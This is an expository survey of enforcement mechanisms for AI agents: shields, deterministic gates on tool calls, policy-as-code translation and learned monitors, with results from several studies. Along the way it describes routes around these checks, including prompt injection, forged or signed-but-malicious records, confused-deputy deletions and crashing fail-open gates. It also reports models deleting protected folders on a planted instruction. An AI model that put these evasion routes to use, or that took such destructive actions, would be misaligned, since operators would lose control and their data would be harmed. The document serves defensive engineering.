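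Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) show in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that limiting the risk of each step doesn't limit the total risk. In one of their examples, an agent twice chooses between a safe route and a shortcut with a 10% chance of failure, then faces an unavoidable 10% risk. Taking one shortcut raises the total risk from 10% to 19%, and taking both raises it to 27.1%. Under a 20% limit on total risk, the agent may take only one. A shield that allows any step that adds at most ten percentage points of risk would allow both, because each shortcut adds only nine when the agent chooses it.

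Keeping a running total solves this example but not the general problem. Heck and colleagues prove that for any permitted risk strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both guarantee the bound and leave every safe policy unchanged. Their proof needs only five states, and the shop can illustrate it. Suppose half of the shop's customers are new and half are returning, the permitted risk is 50%, and with either group the agent can act safely or take a step that is certain to break a rule. An agent that takes the bad step with only one group has a total risk of exactly 50%, so the shield should leave it alone. But an agent that takes it with both groups has a risk of 100%. When a new customer arrives and the agent proposes the bad step, the shield has no information about whether the agent would have done the same with a returning customer.

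A bound on probability concerns all possible executions together, but a shield observes only one, which is the same difficulty that hyperproperties pose for monitors. The shield therefore has to make an assumption about the others. An optimistic shield assumes that the agent would have acted safely in them, so in this example it would let the third agent break the rule every time. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst and blocks the bad step with both groups. In the experiments, pessimistic shields were no more permissive than classical ones.

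Heck and colleagues propose a compromise called the saturated shield, which guarantees the bound and cannot allow any further policy without breaking it. In the example, such a shield could permit the bad step with new customers but never with returning ones. They approximate saturated shields by starting with only the safest actions and adding choices from a log, one at a time, as long as the worst-case total risk stays within the bound. A shield can also learn while it is in use, but only between runs. If it changed during a run, it could permit the bad step with whichever kind of customer came first, and the total risk would again be 100%.

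The table shows some of their results for agents trained to ignore safety. Each cell gives the actual risk, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield allowed. The earlier probabilistic shield limits the increase in risk at each step.

| Task and permitted risk | No shield | Classical shield | Earlier probabilistic shield | Shield built from logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery management, 1% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 1.0%; 79.2% |
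| Battery management, 20% | 47.9% | 0%; 77.1% | 47.9%; 100% | 9.7%; 90.8% |
| Drone delivery, 5% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 0.1%; 21.1% | 5.0%; 25.9% |
| Drone delivery, 20% | 24.0% | 0%; 20.7% | 24.0%; 100% | 20.0%; 65.6% |

In the battery task, the earlier shield blocked nothing, and the risk stayed at 47.9% despite a permitted maximum of 1%. A developer who reads "probabilistic shield" in a product description should therefore ask whether the stated probability applies to each step or to a whole run. The new shields guarantee the limit for a whole run, but only if the developer knows the model's probabilities exactly.

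### Late observations and changing rules

The basic construction assumes that the shield always has access to the current state. If observations arrive late, the shield must account for everything that may have happened since the last one. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) formalises this by requiring that a shield's decision not depend on the observations still missing. If the purchasing agent's bank reports charges a day late, the shield must allow for the largest possible charges during that day.

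An agent may never observe some facts about its environment. Computing safe policies under this partial observability is EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases take exponential time. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs*, methods based on satisfiability solvers nevertheless scale well in practice.

Rules can also change while an agent is running. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, compute one shield for each basic rule in advance and combine the relevant ones as needed. In a robot navigation task, combining them took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds per step, up to five times faster than computing a new shield. The combined shield allows only actions that every individual shield accepts. Some states may have no such action, so it also has to remove those states, then any states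 that lead to them, and so on. For example, suppose one rule requires a reply within an hour of a complaint, and another forbids replies during a fraud check. Each is easy to follow alone, but a long check can make it impossible to follow both.

### Applying shields to language models

A shield for a language model needs a finite set of symbols for what the agent does and what it observes. The tank's shield chooses between "open" and "closed", but a language model can write any text. Tool calls are much easier to translate into symbols than free text because they have names and fields. The amounts in them still cause some difficulty, since shields originally handled only true-or-false statements. Rodríguez and colleagues extend the method to richer data in *Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories*. For free text, a learned classifier will usually have to decide questions such as whether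 an e-mail promises a refund, and its errors will carry over to the shield.

The transfer is more promising when a language model chooses from a few well-defined actions. *SafeTap* (Rodríguez and Sánchez, 2026) applies shield synthesis to a four-legged robot that follows natural-language commands. If the language model misunderstands a command, the shield still limits what the robot does.

Getting a model of the environment is a bigger obstacle. Physics provides one for the water tank. For Atari games, the emulator is an exact model, and Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues used it to check 42 safety properties in 31 games. The best available agents violated most of these properties, and a shield that explored a limited number of future steps in the emulator made the agents safer. Nobody has an emulator of the web or of the shop's customers. A developer could use a sound model in which anything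 can follow any action, but the environment could then force a violation from almost every state, so the shield would block nearly every action.

Alshiekh and colleagues say the main drawback of their method is that it needs a model of the environment. They argue that this is unavoidable whenever the permitted actions depend on the environment's state, which seems right. Shields therefore suit the parts of an agent's work where other parties have few possible moves, such as budgets, access rights and bookings. In the subscription example, a contract that caps later charges at $300 provides most of the model.

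A shield built on an unsound model can still be useful, but it has no guarantee. In *Follow the STARs*, Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2026) developed shields that also enforce liveness properties, such as visiting a place again and again, and proved them correct for environments with a known finite model. They also tested the method on a simulated lunar lander, whose motion was too complex for a provably correct shield, so they used a simple grid as the model and assumed that each thruster command moves the lander by exactly one cell. With suitable settings, the lander came down safely on its pad in 87% of 200 simulations.

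Building a model of the environment also takes skill. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says shielding has stayed out of ordinary practice because it requires expertise in formal methods and substantial engineering. The paper presents a library that connects shield synthesis to common training tools. The library should make existing models easier to use, but someone still has to find out what the environment can do.

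A system can be called a "shield" without solving a game. For example, *ShieldAgent* extracts rules from policy documents and uses probabilistic reasoning to check an agent's actions against them. It may well prevent violations, but it doesn't compute a winning region. Many products with similar names don't solve a game either, so a buyer should ask what model of the environment the product uses and which actions it can prove safe.

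### ProbGuard and learned models

If nobody can write down a model, a developer can try to learn one from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) does this for agents that drive simulated cars or do household tasks. One of its rules forbids a household agent to leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The developer first chooses a few yes-or-no statements, such as "the stove is on" and "the agent is in the kitchen", and each combination of answers is a state. ProbGuard then estimates the probability of moving from one state to another by counting how often this happens in the recorded runs. It uses the resulting Markov chain to calculate the chance that the agent will stay safe from its current state. If that chance falls below a threshold, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

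The household agent ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model:

| Intervention | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| Warning if the chance of staying safe is below 90% | 14.07% | 47.74% |
| Stop if the chance is below 50% | 21.35% | 41.14% |
| Stop if the chance is below 90% | 2.60% | 10.42% |

The warning gives the best balance here because it prevents about two-thirds of unsafe runs and keeps about four-fifths of completed tasks, but the model can ignore it. Stopping the agent is more reliable but removes most of its usefulness at the strict threshold. The driving tests had a similar problem. On safe drives, the false alarm rate rose from zero at a threshold of 30% to 75% at a threshold of 50% and 100% at 70%.

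According to the method's statistical theorem, the researchers would have needed between 185 and 1,016 recordings per model for driving, and between 530 and about 100,000 for household tasks, to estimate the chance of staying safe to within ten percentage points at 95% confidence. They used 30 because, they say, they wanted to test whether the method is useful with little data. The figures in the table are therefore measured rates without a proved bound.

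More recordings wouldn't remove the other limitations. The theorem covers errors in the estimated probabilities but not a poor choice of statements. If the agent behaves differently after reading a certain web page, and no statement records that it has read the page, the model averages over both cases. The chain also assumes that the next state depends only on the current one, whereas a language model's behaviour depends on everything in its context. ProbGuard learns how one agent usually behaves, so a developer who replaces the language model needs new recordings. A shield from a safety game covers any agent, because it accounts for every action an agent could take.

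### Attackers inside and outside the model

A classical shield is designed for a hostile environment, so it needs no extra protection against an attacker who stays within the modelled moves. Even if a malicious supplier charges the full $300 at the worst possible moment, the charge won't overdraw the account. An attacker who takes control of the agent through prompt injection can't overdraw it either, because the shield would block the second subscription regardless of why the agent requested it.

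The guarantee fails if the attacker can do something that the model doesn't include. The supplier might charge $400 in breach of its contract, or persuade the agent to e-mail the company's card number to someone who spends the money elsewhere. An attacker can also corrupt what the shield observes. If the shield checks the agent's inbox to see whether a supplier has waived its charge, a forged message is enough to make it allow another purchase. Reading open charges from the supplier's authenticated billing system would prevent this forgery, but the shop would then have to trust that system.

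Probabilistic shields give weaker protection against attackers, who don't have to follow the probabilities in the model. Even if the model gives a supplier's maximum charge a 1% probability, a hostile supplier can make that charge every time. *Online Shielding for Stochastic Systems* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2020) assumes that other agents act according to known probabilities and leaves hostile behaviour out of scope. One remedy is to use a game model that treats the attacker as an opponent and uses probabilities only for chance events. The library in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* supports such games. ProbGuard is more exposed because a successful prompt injection changes the agent's own behaviour, so recordings of normal runs no longer predict what it will do.

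## Deterministic gates on an agent's tool calls

A shield needs a model of the environment to rule out trouble several steps ahead. A gate does without one, because it only checks the proposed tool call against the rules and the current data. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, define a gate as a function:

g(tool name, arguments, database state) → {allow, reject}

The function reads data without changing it and calls no language model, so the same inputs always give the same answer. When it rejects a call, the harness doesn't run the tool, and it sends the agent the reason for the rejection instead of a result.

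### The refund gate

For the shop's $500 rule, the simplest gate is

g = reject if the tool is "refund" and the amount is above 500; otherwise g = allow

Persuasion doesn't work on a gate like this because the gate only compares two numbers, whatever the customer has told the agent. An attacker has to look instead for a rule that the shop forgot to write, false data that the gate relies on, or a way to move money that doesn't pass through the gate.

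This gate already has a missing rule. The agent can pay the customer $900 in two refunds of $450, and the gate will allow both. To prevent this, the gate needs a running total. If T is the amount already refunded on the order and a is the amount of the proposed refund, the gate should allow the call only if

a > 0 and T + a ≤ 500

The first condition matters because a "refund" of −$400 would otherwise lower the total and make room for further payments.

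| Proposed refund on one order | Check on the amount alone | Total before the call | Check on the running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| $450 | Allow | $0 | Allow |
| $450 | Allow | $450 | Reject |
| $50 | Allow | $450 | Allow |

A customer with three orders can still collect $1,500, so the shop has to decide whether the limit applies per order, per customer or per day.

If the gate adds a refund to the total only after the payment service confirms it, the gate can check two simultaneous calls against the same total of zero. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by recording a reservation before the tool runs. In the shop, the gate would allow the call and add $450 to the total in one indivisible step, then subtract the $450 only if the payment service reports a failure. If the call times out and nobody can tell whether the money went out, the reservation stays,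 so the agent can't exceed the limit by retrying.

### When a check crashes

A gate is a program that can fail if the database doesn't respond or a record lacks a field. Reddy and colleagues made their gates fail open, so the harness logs the error and lets the call through. They wanted to keep bugs in the gates from causing false blocks. As a result, their guarantee holds only as long as no gate crashes, and anyone who found an input that crashed a gate could bypass it.

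LeanGuard, the system that Sankar and colleagues built, fails closed, which means it blocks a call unless it can evaluate every relevant part of the policy. Suppose a rule allows refunds on orders that are not under fraud review. If the review field is missing, a carelessly written program finds no review and allows the refund. LeanGuard treats missing or malformed data as an error rather than a "no", so it blocks the refund.

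LeanGuard's policies consist of permits, requirements and prohibitions. A call runs only if at least one permit covers it, every applicable requirement holds and no prohibition applies. LeanGuard therefore blocks any tool the developer forgot to cover. Rules can also depend on earlier events, for example by requiring the agent to look up an order before changing it. The researchers wrote the system in Lean, a language in which a computer checks mathematical proofs, and proved that the program allows a call only when the written policy does. The proof doesn't cover whether the policy is what the company intended or whether the data are true.

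### Gates on airline bookings

Reddy and colleagues tested their gates on the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which agents serve simulated customers. The airline's tools carry out any well-formed call, and its policy appears only in the prompt. The cancellation tool, for example, may check that a booking exists but not that its fare allows cancellation. In 78% of the failures by GPT-4o-mini, a small model, the final database was wrong even though no tool had reported an error.

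The researchers added four gates. One blocks cancellations that the policy rules out because of the fare, the timing, the insurance or flights already taken. The others check baggage charges, block changes to the number of passengers, and stop the agent from changing a record it hasn't read. The table shows how often agents completed the 50 tasks.

| Model | Runs per task | Without gates | With four gates |
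|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 5 | 29.6% | 42.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, repeated with new random seeds | 15 | 30.8% | 43.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5 | 61.2% | 71.6% |

The small model's result is well supported, because repeating the test gave almost the same gain. Nobody has repeated the GPT-5.2 test, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain is 0.4 to 20.8 percentage points. In that test, the gates still rejected calls from the stronger model in 43 of 250 runs.

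Blocking calls makes the agent more successful because the benchmark grades the final state of the database. A forbidden cancellation that goes through ruins the run, but after a rejected one the agent can still do something else. The gains came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate fired, where GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. The small change on the other 24 tasks could be chance. The agent also became more consistent, completing 26.0% of tasks in all five runs with gates, compared with 8.0% without them.

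The gates varied widely in quality. Reddy and colleagues counted each rejected call as a false block if the benchmark's reference solution makes the same call.

| Gate | Rejections | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
| Read before changing | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% |

The baggage gate was as deterministic as the cancellation gate and reliably blocked the calls its code specified, but the code specified the wrong condition. Developers should therefore audit each gate separately, because an overall improvement can hide a gate that mostly blocks legitimate work.

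In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, and agents without them in at most one of 16. A stricter prompt would probably not have helped, because the customer had misled the agent about the facts, not the rule. In another task, the agent kept getting the same rejection and failed all five runs. A gate can guarantee that a forbidden call doesn't run, but the agent still has to find a permitted way to finish the task.

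Gates don't always raise task success. Sankar and colleagues tested LeanGuard on τ²-bench's airline, retail and telecom tasks with five Qwen models. Agents executed at least 33 calls forbidden by the formal policy without LeanGuard and none with it. Success was 72.7% without LeanGuard, 68.9% when the rejection reported only that the call had not run, and 70.9% when it also identified the broken rule. The retail tools may explain part of the difference from the airline study, because they already reject many forbidden calls. When Reddy and colleagues added gates to eight retail tasks, success fell from 62.5% to 57.8%, a drop that could be due to chance. If a company controls its own tools, the simplest gate is a check inside the tool.

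### Facts the agent never receives

Suppose a user asks an office assistant to share the onboarding folder with David Liu, a new engineer. The assistant finds three files with harmless names and shares them all. One of them, "Team Reference Sheet", is a headcount plan that HR had put there temporarily and that only HR and management may read. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) introduces PhantomPolicy, a benchmark of 60 such cases and 60 harmless ones. In each risky case, the agent's context lacks the fact that makes the action a violation.

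The five models tested, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, broke the rules in 54 to 59 of the 60 risky cases. Their system prompt told them to be proactive and not to ask unnecessary questions, so a more cautious prompt would probably have reduced violations. When the researchers added the company's general rules to the prompt, but still not the facts about each file and person, the violation rate fell from 95.3% to 40.7%, with individual models ranging from 25% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 85% for GPT-5.4 nano.

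Wu and Gong then built Sentinel, a check that has the missing facts. It keeps a graph of the company's people, documents, projects and groups, and gives each a label such as "internal" or "HR only". Before a call that sends, shares or deletes something, Sentinel applies the changes the call would cause to a temporary copy of the graph and tests the result against seven conditions. It then allows the call, blocks it or asks for clarification. If an agent reads an internal financial report and later tries to e-mail a summary to an outside partner, Sentinel adds a link from the report to the partner in the copy and blocks the e-mail.

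Sentinel judged 93.0% of the runs correctly, compared with 68.8% for a filter that searched the visible content for dollar amounts and words such as "salary". It caught 267 of 304 violations, while the filter caught 122. The comparison mainly shows how much access to the relevant facts helps. Wu and Gong gave Sentinel all of those facts, wrote both the test cases and Sentinel's conditions, and intended the filter as a simple reference, much less capable than a commercial product. They didn't test how well the models would do with the same facts in their context.

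A real company's records are less complete. When the researchers randomly deleted people and documents from the graph, the share of violations Sentinel caught fell from 100% in this test to 86.8% with 90% of the entries left, and to 51.6% with half left. Removing only the labels that separate internal from external lowered it to 40%. None of the random deletions caused false alarms, so no one would have learned of the gap from complaints about blocked work. The shop could block every file without a label, which would replace missed violations with false blocks that employees notice and report.

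### Forged records and misused permissions

A gate's data can also be wrong because an attacker wrote them. Leong (2026) tested a defence against this in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*, which first appeared in August and which he corrected heavily in October. The defence is a reference monitor, which in security means a component that every access to a resource has to pass through.

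Leong's monitor requires every record that enters the agent's context to carry a tag computed from the record's content and a secret key. It rejects records whose tag is missing, wrong, expired or already used. For deletions, the surrounding software issues a token that covers one folder. The model never receives the token, and the monitor compares it with the file path in the model's tool call. The sandbox tests used GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

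| Test | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, replayed or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected |
| Signed record requests a deletion, no token issued | 150 | No deletions |
| Signed record requests a deletion outside the token's folder | 108 | No deletions |
| Signed record requests a deletion inside the token's folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 |
| Legitimate deletion inside the folder | 150 | Files deleted in 120 |
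| Legitimate request that needs no token | 150 | Agent called a tool in 146 |

Across all 1,350 trials, the monitor never allowed a file outside a token's folder to be removed. In 34 attempts, the path looked as if it was inside the folder but went through a symbolic link, a file-system entry that points to another location. A check that compared only the text of the paths would have allowed all 34, but the monitor worked out where each link led before deciding. A gate should likewise check what a call will do, since its arguments may be misleading.

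The 31 misused deletions are examples of what security researchers call the confused deputy problem, in which someone without a permission gets a program that has it to act on their behalf. In these trials, the record that requested the deletion was malicious, but a legitimate component had signed it. The tag identified the signer but didn't show that anyone had authorised the deletion. The refund gate has the same weakness, because a customer who invents a convincing complaint can still get $500. Narrower permissions can't rule out such misuse, but they limit the damage.

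Leong acknowledges that a perfect score means only that the software worked as intended, because the checks reject bad tags by design and the 750 trials with bad records ended before any model ran. The score doesn't measure how well the monitor would withstand an adaptive attack, and Leong did not test stolen keys or simultaneous requests. Only 33 of the 473 cases in a separate set of attacks exercised the checks, but they revealed a bug. The monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future because the record's computed age was negative. The corrected version also withdraws statements that the code and data were public and that Leong had notified the model vendors. A limit on output length caused most of the 30 failures among legitimate deletions, and with a higher limit 144 of 150 succeeded.

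The study also measured how often models delete files without a monitor. The agent's memory contained a record telling it to preserve a project folder and a planted record that falsely claimed the authority to order a cleanup. Leong scored the same 14,294 trials, on 29 models, in three ways:

| What counts as a violation | Average rate |
|---|---|
| A delete call that names the protected folder | 1.21% |
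| A delete call that names the protected folder or a folder that contains it | 12.9% |
| Any delete call | 20.2% |

The protected folder was "/workspace/project", but models that called the delete tool usually named "/workspace". On a real computer, deleting that folder would normally delete the project too, but the first rule counts the call as harmless. Leong fixed the first rule before collecting data and chose the second after seeing the results. The August version reported only the 1.21%. The second figure seems closer to what the files' owner would care about, although the deletions were simulated and nothing was lost. A gate that searched each call for the text "/workspace/project" would miss most of the destructive calls, as the first rule did.

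### Routes around the gate

Sankar and colleagues also tested LeanGuard on DTap, a benchmark of prompt injection attacks. The attack success rate fell from 57.9% to 5.9% when the user was the attacker, and from 22.3% to 3.8% when the attack came through content the agent read. Much of this protection came from denying the agents permission to change anything, which also cut success on legitimate tasks from 53.1% to 12.5%. The telecom tasks are a fairer test because they rarely require changes. On those tasks, the success rate of attacks by the user fell from 55.1% to 2.4%, while legitimate success stayed at about 75%.

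Some attacks do their harm through the text of the reply and need no tool call. In customer service and travel, these attacks succeeded 30.2% of the time with LeanGuard and 41.0% without it. A gate on tool calls doesn't check replies, so the refund agent could still promise a customer $900 in writing.

An agent can also use general-purpose tools to get around a gate. If the refund agent can run code and knows the payment service's password, it can send money without calling the refund tool. LeanGuard blocks shell commands because it can't determine their effects. Leong's monitor didn't cover a code-execution tool that one model tried to call three times, and the calls did no harm only because the sandbox didn't run any code. The shop is safest if only the gate has the payment password, because every payment then has to go through the gate.

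### From written policy to policy code

Companies write their policies in ordinary language, and someone has to turn them into code before a gate can enforce them. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a program could enforce 93 (74%) of 126 requirements for a customer service agent, a car's voice assistant and a medical records assistant. All but five of the 93 needed only simple measures, such as comparing an argument with a database or asking the user to confirm. The other 33 concerned the agent's tone, unsupported statements, the order of steps in a conversation, or matters of common sense. The estimate is rough, partly because language models wrote the medical policy.

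*Prose2Policy (P2P)* (2026) reviews research that found translating policies into rules by hand to be slow and error-prone, because policy documents are often ambiguous. In *ActPlane* (2026), an agent running GPT-5.5 translated 607 written policies for about $0.03 each, compared with roughly $11 for an engineer's time. *ActPlane* tested only whether the rules would compile, though, and a rule that compiles can still mean something different from the original policy.

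*Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) adds two checks. One language model drafts rules in Cedar, a policy language from Amazon Web Services. Ordinary software then looks for syntax errors, fields that don't exist, and rules that contradict each other or have no effect. A second language model judges whether the rules match the meaning of the original text, and the first model revises them. Cedar doesn't store anything between requests, so a rule like the $500 limit needs another component to keep the running total.

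Mondl and colleagues replayed recorded runs of the medical assistant against the generated rules, which covered more of the written policy than the guardrails Hong and colleagues had programmed by hand. But on ordinary tasks, the rules blocked 85 of the 86 runs in which an agent already under those guardrails tried to change a record. The researchers count these blocks as violations of the wider policy. The two rules that fired most often require the agent to restate the patient's identity and get confirmation before any change, and an agent in a recording can't respond to a rejection by taking those steps. The study didn't measure how many tasks agents could still complete, so it's unclear whether the generated policy is thorough or unusable.

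Software can find a rule that refers to a missing field, but it can't tell whether a valid rule has the right meaning. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) separates two requirements: every relevant sentence of the policy needs a rule, and every rule needs a sentence that justifies it. To test the second, the paper uses back-translation, in which a model describes each rule in plain language without seeing the original sentence. Comparing the description with that sentence reveals many of the errors.

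In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), back-translation found 26 of 31 translation errors, or 24 when a model from another family judged. Most of the 31 were obvious once someone compared the texts, because the rule had lost the permission or duty. The missed errors dropped a condition or named the wrong object but stayed close to the original wording. For example, the shop's policy might allow refunds without a return "if the parcel was lost in transit". A rule that omits "in transit" would read almost the same but would also cover parcels the customer lost.

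A person who knows the policy should therefore review the result. Sankar and colleagues let a language model draft LeanGuard's rules for τ²-bench and then corrected them by hand. The final policies had 45 rules in 583 lines, short enough to read in full. They note that their proofs would not catch an error made at this stage. Many other systems skip the review, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) criticises them for relying on a single unchecked call to a language model. A gate built that way applies its rules exactly, including any mistakes the model made in writing them.

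### Matching each policy to its enforcement

Baracaldo proposes enforcing each policy with the strictest mechanism that its wording is precise enough to allow. A program can enforce a list of banned words exactly, while a ban on hateful speech needs a trained classifier, and a company can use both. Under this scheme, relying on a prompt for a rule that a program could enforce is a mistake.

The proposal is sensible, and most of it follows established practice in computer security. That practice includes keeping the rules separate from the application, so that the shop can change its refund limit without editing the agent's code, and checking the rules for conflicts. For example, one policy might forbid an agent to send e-mail while another requires it to alert an emergency contact if a user seems at risk of self-harm. If the rules are formal, software can often find such a conflict in advance,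 and the company can decide which rule takes priority.

A company can make a vague rule enforceable by rewording it more precisely. Hong and colleagues discuss the airline rule "Do not proactively offer compensation unless the user explicitly asks for it". A program can't reliably decide what counts as asking. It could instead block the compensation tool until the customer sends the exact word "compensation", and it could enforce that rule every time. But a customer who wrote "I'd like my money back for the delay" would get nothing, even though the original rule would have allowed a payment.

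## Learned monitors

A learned monitor can judge whether a customer has asked for compensation, which would let the airline keep its compensation rule as written. The monitor takes a customer's message, an agent's reply or a proposed tool call and returns a score, and ordinary code blocks anything that scores too high. Developers can use monitors for conditions that nobody knows how to program, including the shop's rule against misleading replies, but they have to accept some mistakes.

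### Scores and thresholds

A developer can prompt a general-purpose language model for a verdict, or train a smaller model on labelled examples of violations and permitted cases. Either way, let s(x) be the score for text x and t the threshold. The enforcement rule is

block x if s(x) ≥ t

The monitor misses a violation that scores below the threshold t and falsely blocks a permitted text that scores t or more. Lowering t reduces misses but adds false blocks, and raising it does the opposite, so reducing both requires a better monitor.

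Suppose the shop's agent writes 100,000 replies, of which 100 are misleading. With invented error rates, three thresholds might work out like this:

| Threshold | Violations missed | Permitted replies blocked | Misleading replies sent | Good replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 0.1% | 40 | 100 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 1% | 10 | 999 |
| 0.2 | 2% | 8% | 2 | 7,992 |

At the middle threshold, the monitor blocks 1,089 replies, about 92% of which are fine. The monitor is fairly accurate, but misleading replies are so rare that false blocks outnumber correct ones. If a shop employee can review a blocked reply in a minute, reviewing all of them takes about 18 hours. If customers get no answer when a reply is blocked, this many false blocks may be unacceptable.

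*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic set thresholds for two monitors that block information about chemical weapons. Anthropic tried many combinations of thresholds and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safeguards, while keeping false blocks within fixed limits. For example, the monitors could raise the false-block rate on everyday multi-turn conversations by at most half a percentage point.

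Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a much more cautious setting for cybersecurity requests to Claude Fable 5. The company deliberately blocks some requests that are probably harmless, letting through only those that look clearly safe. Blocked requests go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which makes a false block less disruptive. But Anthropic later cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, according to Constantin's *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026).

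### Reading the input, the output or the activations

A monitor on the input can stop a request before the model processes it, but it can't consider the model's answer. A monitor on the output checks the text that the customer would receive, but it can miss a violation if the text's meaning depends on the request, for example when a user and the model have agreed on code words. A monitor on tool calls runs at the same point as a gate and can use the same data, such as the order record.

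Monitors can also read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes each token. The usual tool is a linear probe, which calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w and b are weights learned from labelled examples, and σ converts the result to a number between 0 and 1. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate monitor with 4 billion parameters. Their probes average the result over several tokens so that one unusual word doesn't stop a harmless reply.

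The probe performed almost as well as a separate monitor fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5 on about 7,000 recorded jailbreak exchanges. But a probe needs access to the model's internals, so a shop that rents its model from a provider can't add one itself. A probe also works only for behaviour that leaves a recognisable pattern in the activations. An incorrect delivery date may leave no such pattern, because whether the date is correct depends on the shop's records.

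### Exact enforcement of an uncertain verdict

*Language Model Security Modules* (Zhang, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "mediation correctness", meaning that the software applies a monitor's verdict as the policy requires, from "policy effectiveness", meaning that the verdict is right. A developer can guarantee mediation correctness exactly with ordinary engineering. If the monitor scores a misleading reply at 0.3 and the threshold is 0.5, the software applies the policy correctly by sending the reply, even though the verdict is wrong.

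Their system holds each reply until the required checks have run and refuses if one fails to run. In 384 tests, the researchers cut off the monitor's access to the activations after startup, and the system refused every request. Servers process many users' requests together, which makes it harder to apply each verdict to the right request. When the researchers removed the mechanisms that keep each score attached to its own request, the server released 878 responses to harmful prompts that the same policy would otherwise have refused.

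In measurements on the small model Qwen3-4B, probes reduced the success rate of one benchmark's harmful requests from 39.4% to 3.3% but raised the false refusal rate on another from 0.8% to 3.1%. The study did not cover attackers who adapt to a particular monitor.

Companies also sometimes fail to enforce a monitor's decisions. Sharma and colleagues received a report of an apparently complete jailbreak, which was caused by a software error that let through up to 128 more tokens after the monitor had flagged the reply. Some traffic also never reaches the monitor. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, reports that Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers were off for 133 million exchanges with contractors over 11 months. The trusted base therefore includes the software that sends text to the monitor and acts on the result.

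### A policy in the prompt compared with an external guard

PolicyGym, a dataset from October 2026, allows a fairly direct comparison of prompting with monitoring. Shang, Du and colleagues built it from simulated software environments with working tools and databases (*AgentPolicyForge*, 2026). Its policies follow ten templates, such as limits on amounts, access only to a user's own records, and approval by two people. Every violation uses a permitted tool in a forbidden way, so a list of allowed tools would catch none of them.

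Claude Sonnet 5 acted as the agent, first without the policy and then with it in the prompt. Several guards then judged tool calls that the agent had proposed without the policy. Each guard received the request, the proposed call, the policy and the relevant data, but not the call's result. The researchers trained one of the guards from the open model Qwen3-14B. In each of ten rounds, another model wrote new requests, and the guard trained on a balanced set of permitted and forbidden calls, including calls it had misjudged.

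The in-domain test has 1,070 episodes and the out-of-domain test has 304, half of them threats and half benign. The out-of-domain scenarios come from groups absent from the training data but use the same policy templates. In the table, "violations" is the share of threat episodes in which a forbidden call got through, and "false blocks" is the share of benign episodes with a refusal or blocked call.

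| System | In-domain violations | In-domain false blocks | Out-of-domain violations | Out-of-domain false blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5, no policy | 98.5% | 0.0% | 99.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, policy in prompt | 14.8% | 8.8% | 13.2% | 9.2% |
| PolicyGuard-4B, a guard trained on other data | 32.5% | 2.8% | 28.3% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6-luna, untrained | 16.6% | 15.1% | 13.8% | 19.1% |
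| Claude Haiku 4.5, untrained | 10.5% | 5.2% | 14.5% | 6.6% |
| Clef-Flash, untrained | 13.5% | 12.2% | 10.5% | 13.2% |
| Phi-4, untrained | 15.0% | 28.4% | 17.1% | 31.6% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained, single-shot prompt | 24.5% | 10.7% | 27.0% | 11.2% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained, decomposed prompt | 16.1% | 7.7% | 19.1% | 7.9% |
| Qwen3-14B, untrained, fused prompt | 19.6% | 3.6% | 17.1% | 2.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, trained, fused prompt | 8.2% | 7.5% | 7.9% | 5.9% |

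("Untrained" means that the researchers did not train the guard on their policy data.)

The violation rate without a policy is high because the researchers built the threat episodes from forbidden calls that an agent without the policy had made. Putting the policy in the prompt prevented most of these violations. The trained guard let through 40% to 44% fewer violations than the prompted agent and blocked slightly less legitimate work. But an external guard isn't always better than a prompt, since GPT-6-luna as a guard let through about as many violations as the prompted agent and blocked far more benign requests.

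The comparison is also uneven because an agent that has the policy can revise its plan, such as by proposing a smaller transfer, while the guards could only judge fixed proposals. The study measured which calls got through but not whether the agent finished its task, so it doesn't show which arrangement would be more useful to customers.

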